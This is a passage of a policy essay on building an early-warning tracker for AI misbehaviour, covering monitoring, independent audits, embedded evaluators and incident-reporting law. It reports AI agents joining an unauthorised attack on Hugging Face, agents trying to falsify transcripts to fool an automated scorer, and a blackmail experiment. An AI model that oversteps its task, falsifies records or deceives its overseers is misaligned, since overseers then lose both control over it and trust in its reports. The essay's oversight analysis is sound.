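A trigger based on observed AI misbehaviour would have a similar problem, because better auditing also raises the observed rate. A company that introduced an excellent new monitor could set off the trigger and have to slow down, while a competitor with a poor monitor carried on.

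Companies might then choose not to look very hard for misbehaviour. The economist Charles Goodhart argued that an indicator can lose its meaning once people base policy on it. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis are relaxed about this for the credit gap, since it might stop predicting crises because the buffers had prevented them. But AI companies, unlike banks, would themselves be measuring what triggered the restrictions on them. Johnston's zones partly address this problem, because deteriorating measurements are enough to count as red. A trigger could likewise apply to any company whose monitors failed to catch enough planted misbehaviour, whatever rate of real misbehaviour they observed.

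Judgement has also failed. About two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI staff let a cybersecurity evaluation continue after an alert. Pausing it for a few days would have done very little harm, so under the cost-loss rule a small chance of serious trouble would have justified a pause.

The response to a warning could depend on how disruptive each step is and how easily it can be reversed. A warning could automatically require minor, reversible steps, such as stopping an evaluation or bringing in outside inspectors, because a false alarm would do little harm compared with the harm hesitation can do. Slowing training for months or halting it requires judgement, because no available indicator is reliable enough to justify either step automatically. Officials who decided not to act could still be required to publish their reasons, as bank authorities are.

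Restrictions on AI would need the opposite timing from the bank rules. Regulators announce an increase in the buffer up to 12 months ahead so that banks can raise the money, and they can release it immediately in a crisis to keep banks lending. AI restrictions would need to start immediately and end slowly, after auditors had checked that the repairs worked. That makes each false alarm more disruptive, which is another reason to keep the automatic responses small.

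### Can public information replace central control?

EleutherAI's argument that shared information could partly replace central control is strongest where people can protect themselves. A hospital that sees rising odds of misbehaviour can stop letting AI agents change patient records, and it benefits even if no other hospital does the same. Each hospital can also use its own cost ratio, which a single national rule wouldn't allow.

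The argument is much weaker when the benefit goes to everyone. Suppose ten equally large companies are developing AI, and each would lose 100 units in a takeover and 20 by pausing. A company that pauses alone removes a tenth of the risk, and if all ten pause, there is no takeover. A trusted warning system now puts the chance of takeover at 50%.

If all ten companies pause, each saves 50 units on average and gives up 20, so every company is better off. A company that pauses alone saves only 5 units and still gives up 20. Even if takeover were certain, pausing alone would save it only 10. So even if all ten companies fully believed the warning, none would have a selfish reason to pause.

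Real companies are not this selfish, and OpenAI did pause on its own in 2026, though only briefly. The same reasoning applies to engineers who consider resigning, since an engineer who resigns gives up a salary and barely slows the company down. It applies less to voters, who give up very little by voting. But voters influence AI development mainly by electing governments that regulate it, so in their case the information helps to create central control instead of replacing it.

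Bank regulators faced a version of this problem. If one country raised its buffer, foreign banks without the extra requirement could take business from local ones, and the risky lending would continue. The Basel Committee's solution is reciprocity. When a country raises its buffer, up to the 2.5% limit, other countries require their own banks to hold the same buffer against loans they make there. A bank's home country can demand more but not less. Each country enforces the rules on its own banks, so the system works without a world regulator.

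Under a similar agreement on AI, each company or country in the example would have promised to pause provided that the others did. Each would then compare a cost of 20 with a saving of 50, so the warning would lead to a pause. This is less centralised than giving one body control over all AI development, but besides publishing information, it requires the parties to make binding promises before the warning arrives.

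A joint pause would also be harder to check than reciprocity in banking. A bank's accounts show each loan and the borrower's country, but a company could train a model in secret. Reciprocity in banking also uses credit and GDP figures that most countries were already collecting. Countries would need comparable figures on AI misbehaviour before they could agree when a joint pause should begin, and most of those figures now come from the companies that would have to pause.

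## Who could run the system and be believed

Most of what a warning system needs to track happens inside a few companies, and any restriction that followed a warning would hurt those companies. Outsiders sometimes see an incident, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, but nobody outside a company can see an AI agent quietly writing a weak test for its successor. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026) reports that much of the testing still takes place within the companies that develop the models.

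### What a tracker needs from the companies

A tracker based on Johnston's forecast would need four kinds of data, and outsiders currently get a little of each:

| Data | What outsiders can see now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour rates in AI development work | Occasional figures, such as OpenAI's count of flags in a simulation of its internal coding tasks | Regular figures for real work, with the number of tasks and an estimate of what monitors miss |
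| The same audit repeated on successive models | Scores for several models in each Anthropic system card | An audit and a judge model that stay the same from one card to the next |
| Old models, audit tools and working contexts | Petri, and models whose developers released the weights | The weights of closed models and the environments they worked in |
| Incident reports | Companies' own accounts, often months late | A complete log, including incidents that harmed nobody outside the company |

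The third row matters most for retrospective audits, which are impossible if the old model no longer exists. EleutherAI therefore recommends that companies archive model weights, the software that runs the audits, and the context in which each model was developed.

Keeping the weights is easy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The working context is harder to keep because it includes the files, tools and other agents the model worked with, and some of that material is secret or belongs to customers. An archive of powerful models would also attract thieves.

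OpenAI's treatment of the main model in the Hugging Face attack shows that an archived model can be of little use to anyone. The company deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. Somebody with the key could still audit it in five years, but only if OpenAI allowed the audit and had kept the environment.

Outsiders would need some assurance that an archived model was the original. When a company first used a model, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file and reveals nothing about its contents. Records of agents' actions also need protection, since agents may try to falsify them. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

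METR wants companies to log every incident systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, METR would have independent researchers do the investigating, or at least review the results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The first serious trial of that idea came within days. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to study how its agents had behaved in the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail:

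| | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | Time to read most of the material themselves |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about 26 June to 13 July | Earlier incidents in training, and break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files | Direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
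| People and models | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Any use of the main model |
| Money | About $400,000 of free computing credits | Payment, which METR refuses for such work |
| Publication | A public report, with a statement on whether important redactions went unexplained | The right to publish non-public information that OpenAI wanted removed |

The investigators' access improved as the work went on. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. This matters for a tracker because a company that chooses the sample can affect the result without hiding or falsifying anything.

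Critics thought the terms were far too restrictive. In comments on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader objected to calling a report independent when the company under investigation could redact it and refuse access next time. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as US air-crash investigators, with a law to compel access after serious incidents. Others pointed out that the investigators had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. In one case, an AI analyst's summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

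METR concedes that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and the report is unflattering to OpenAI. It describes about 700 agents joining an attack that they recognised was outside their task.

The limits on scope are the larger problem for an early warning system. The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Johnston's forecast depends on similar questions. The report is good evidence about what happened during one week in July but gives little evidence about how OpenAI's models are likely to develop.

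The cost, however, looks manageable. If each of the 59 incidents in Manifold Security's sample needed $400,000 of computing, the total would be about $24 million, and most of them are much smaller than this one. By comparison, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator who arrives after an incident sees only what the company has kept and is willing to share. In September 2026, Amodei pledged to have outsiders inside his company all the time, with about as much access as employees, and Altman promised to match this. The two companies have since taken rather different approaches.

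Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing this sort of tie. Accenture's staff may do honest work, but a favorable report from a business partner won't persuade anyone who already had doubts.

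The arrangement with METR, announced in October, is much stronger. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged advice and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

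OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six for four months. It is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed.
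- **Transluce** has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** is studying the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz welcomes the work and the choice of evaluators, but he argues it falls well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, they can talk to only some of the staff, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This seems right, because the projects are useful research but have fixed questions, and an embedded evaluator is supposed to notice things nobody thought to ask about.

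Information could still get lost under Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

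Employees also have to feel free to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the three said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. Both policies are only a few weeks old, and they will be tested when an employee tells an evaluator something embarrassing.

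The teams are also very small. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He points out that large banks, which Anthropic used as its comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Small teams can still find serious problems. In March 2026, METR reported that one employee had discovered several new weaknesses in three weeks of attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. But when six people find nothing, there may still be problems in areas they didn't examine.

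### What the law requires

All of this access is voluntary, and so is the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September. The law requires less than one might expect. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to large developers of the most advanced models, while the EU's Code of Practice is something that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The main reporting rules are:

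| | Relevant events | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An annual summary without names |
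| New York, RAISE Act | Broadly similar to California's | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | An annual report from the office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of infrastructure; serious security breaches, including a model copying out its own weights | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing automatically |

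The Hugging Face attack, one of the most serious AI incidents so far, shows how much these rules could miss. Nobody died or was injured, so California's loss-of-control clause would not apply. The deception clause might apply, since it excludes tests designed to bring out deception, but this was a test of hacking. METR found that many of the agents wanted to falsify their own transcripts, but in the cases it saw, they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff. A company's lawyers could reasonably argue either way about whether the clause covers this.

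A federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a similar gap. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to throttle or shut down their most powerful models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says developers would have to report a loss of control only if it happened outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a structured test, so the requirement might not have covered it.

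The exclusion has a sensible reason, since a company that had to report every bad test result might run fewer tests. A better rule might exempt whatever stays inside the test environment but require companies to report anything that gets out.

Even perfect incident reporting would give a tracker only the last of its four kinds of data. A steady rise in the rate of misbehaviour from 2.5% to 4% might never produce a reportable event. Developers do have to publish other material. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that California and New York already require a safety framework and system cards for their leading models. Anthropic wants a federal law that also requires regular reports on a company's overall risk and at least one qualified independent evaluator.

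Such a law would help, but a tracker also needs standard definitions, the number of tasks used to calculate each rate, and a requirement that companies keep old models. Without these, two companies' risk reports could both be honest but impossible to compare.

### Who could host it

No existing body has good access, real independence and wide trust. The entries here are judgements, because nobody has tried any of these hosts in this role:

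| Host | Access | Independence | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI institute | Good if a law lets it demand data, otherwise by invitation | Separate from the companies, but its ministers may be promoting the industry | Depends on how people feel about the government |
| Intelligence body | Can protect secrets and add information about foreign developers | Answers to the government and publishes little | Low for claims that nobody else can check |
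| Independent organisation | By agreement, which a company can end | No products to defend, but it needs the companies' goodwill | Probably highest among researchers |
| International body | Whatever members and companies pass on | No single country controls it, but members may block findings | Best chance of being believed by rival countries |

The first two can overlap. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute appointed Adam Beaumont, the former head of AI at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. His background is useful for handling secrets, but it might make foreign companies warier of sharing theirs.

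METR's first *Frontier Risk Report* shows that an independent organisation can get access to AI companies' internal models, but has to give up some control over what it discloses. METR persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to let it test these models and read their reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made clear that this was notice, not a request for approval.

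But the companies also had what METR calls a silent exit option. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim, partly to protect its working relationships. These compromises may be acceptable in a pilot. In a permanent tracker, a silent exit option would be a serious flaw, because the company with the worst figures would have the strongest reason to leave, and the published average would improve when it did.

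Funding raises a similar problem. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the difficulty is, as always, money and who pays the evaluators. If a company pays, the evaluator has an incentive to please it. If philanthropists pay, critics may suspect that the evaluator shares its donors' fears about AI. A compulsory levy on all large developers, distributed by a third party, would avoid most of these problems but would require a law.

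Dividing the work among several bodies is probably the most promising arrangement. A government body would have the legal power to demand data and punish false answers. An independent organisation would calculate the readings and publish them without needing anyone's permission. An international body could check that countries were using the same definitions, which a joint pause would require. However, more people would handle secret material, and a dispute between the bodies could delay a warning. The arrangement is also politically unlikely in the United States for now, since President Trump has praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing".

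More access also creates more places to attack. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models. Its update also describes a second security incident. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A host with access to every leading company's unreleased models would be a far more attractive target, so it would need security closer to an intelligence agency's than a research charity's.

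### Training to the test

Developers already fix the failures that known tests reveal, which can raise a score without improving behaviour elsewhere. They have a stronger reason to do this once a government or the public watches an indicator, even if they don't mean to cheat.

The usual defence against a model learning the test is to keep part of the test secret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2.5% of both the public and the secret scenarios. After more training, the rate falls to 0.5% on the public scenarios but only to 2.4% on the secret ones. The gap between the two rates, 1.9 percentage points, is roughly how much of the 2-point improvement on the public scenarios came from learning the test.

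But secrecy makes the result harder to trust, because nobody outside the host can check whether the scenarios are fair. The scenarios also don't stay secret for long if the model runs on the company's own computers, where staff can read every prompt. The host would have to keep writing new scenarios and reuse some old ones each time to keep the results comparable.

Evaluators can also look for gaming in the training process, since a long training history is harder to fake than a score. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" of questions that OpenAI answered about GPT-5, which made METR more confident that the test and monitoring results were not misleading. That confidence depends on OpenAI having answered honestly. Apollo's new project goes further by testing the claim, among others, that training gave OpenAI's models no incentive to subvert their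 developers. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo has access to training data and records of interventions for this.

Retrospective audits are probably the best protection, since a company can't train a 2026 model to pass an audit written in 2028. The published fingerprint would prevent the company from swapping in a better-behaved model for the audit. The main disadvantage is again the delay.

### Suppressed and exaggerated warnings

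A host could also misuse an accurate reading. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead might hold back a bad result until after an election or a product launch. National statistics offices deal with this by announcing publication dates long in advance, so people notice if a figure is missing. A tracker could do the same, and show where anything has been redacted. Only routine readings would follow the schedule, because an urgent warning could not wait for the next date.

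Exaggeration is just as real a danger, and AI safety research has some history of it. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many tests for scheming because they relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute compared them with 1970s research in which scientists read too much into apes' use of sign language.

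Transformer's main example is Anthropic's blackmail experiment. The researchers kept closing off a model's other options until it threatened to reveal a fictional employee's affair. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, said they had wanted a shocking demonstration to educate people about the risks. Much of the press coverage left out how hard they had worked to get that result. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, used the experiment to argue that such research was designed to grab headlines.

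The demonstration was legitimate as a demonstration, but a tracker that presented results like this as a rate would give its opponents an easy reason to ignore it, even when its warnings were correct.

The host could reduce the temptation to exaggerate by fixing its methods and wording before it sees the data, and by having a second team, with different funders, calculate the reading separately. If a sceptical team and a worried one both found that misbehaviour had doubled, it would be hard to accuse either of inventing the increase. This would roughly double the cost of the analysis, and the teams would sometimes disagree. Companies would then quote whichever figure suited them, but readers would see how uncertain the measurement was.
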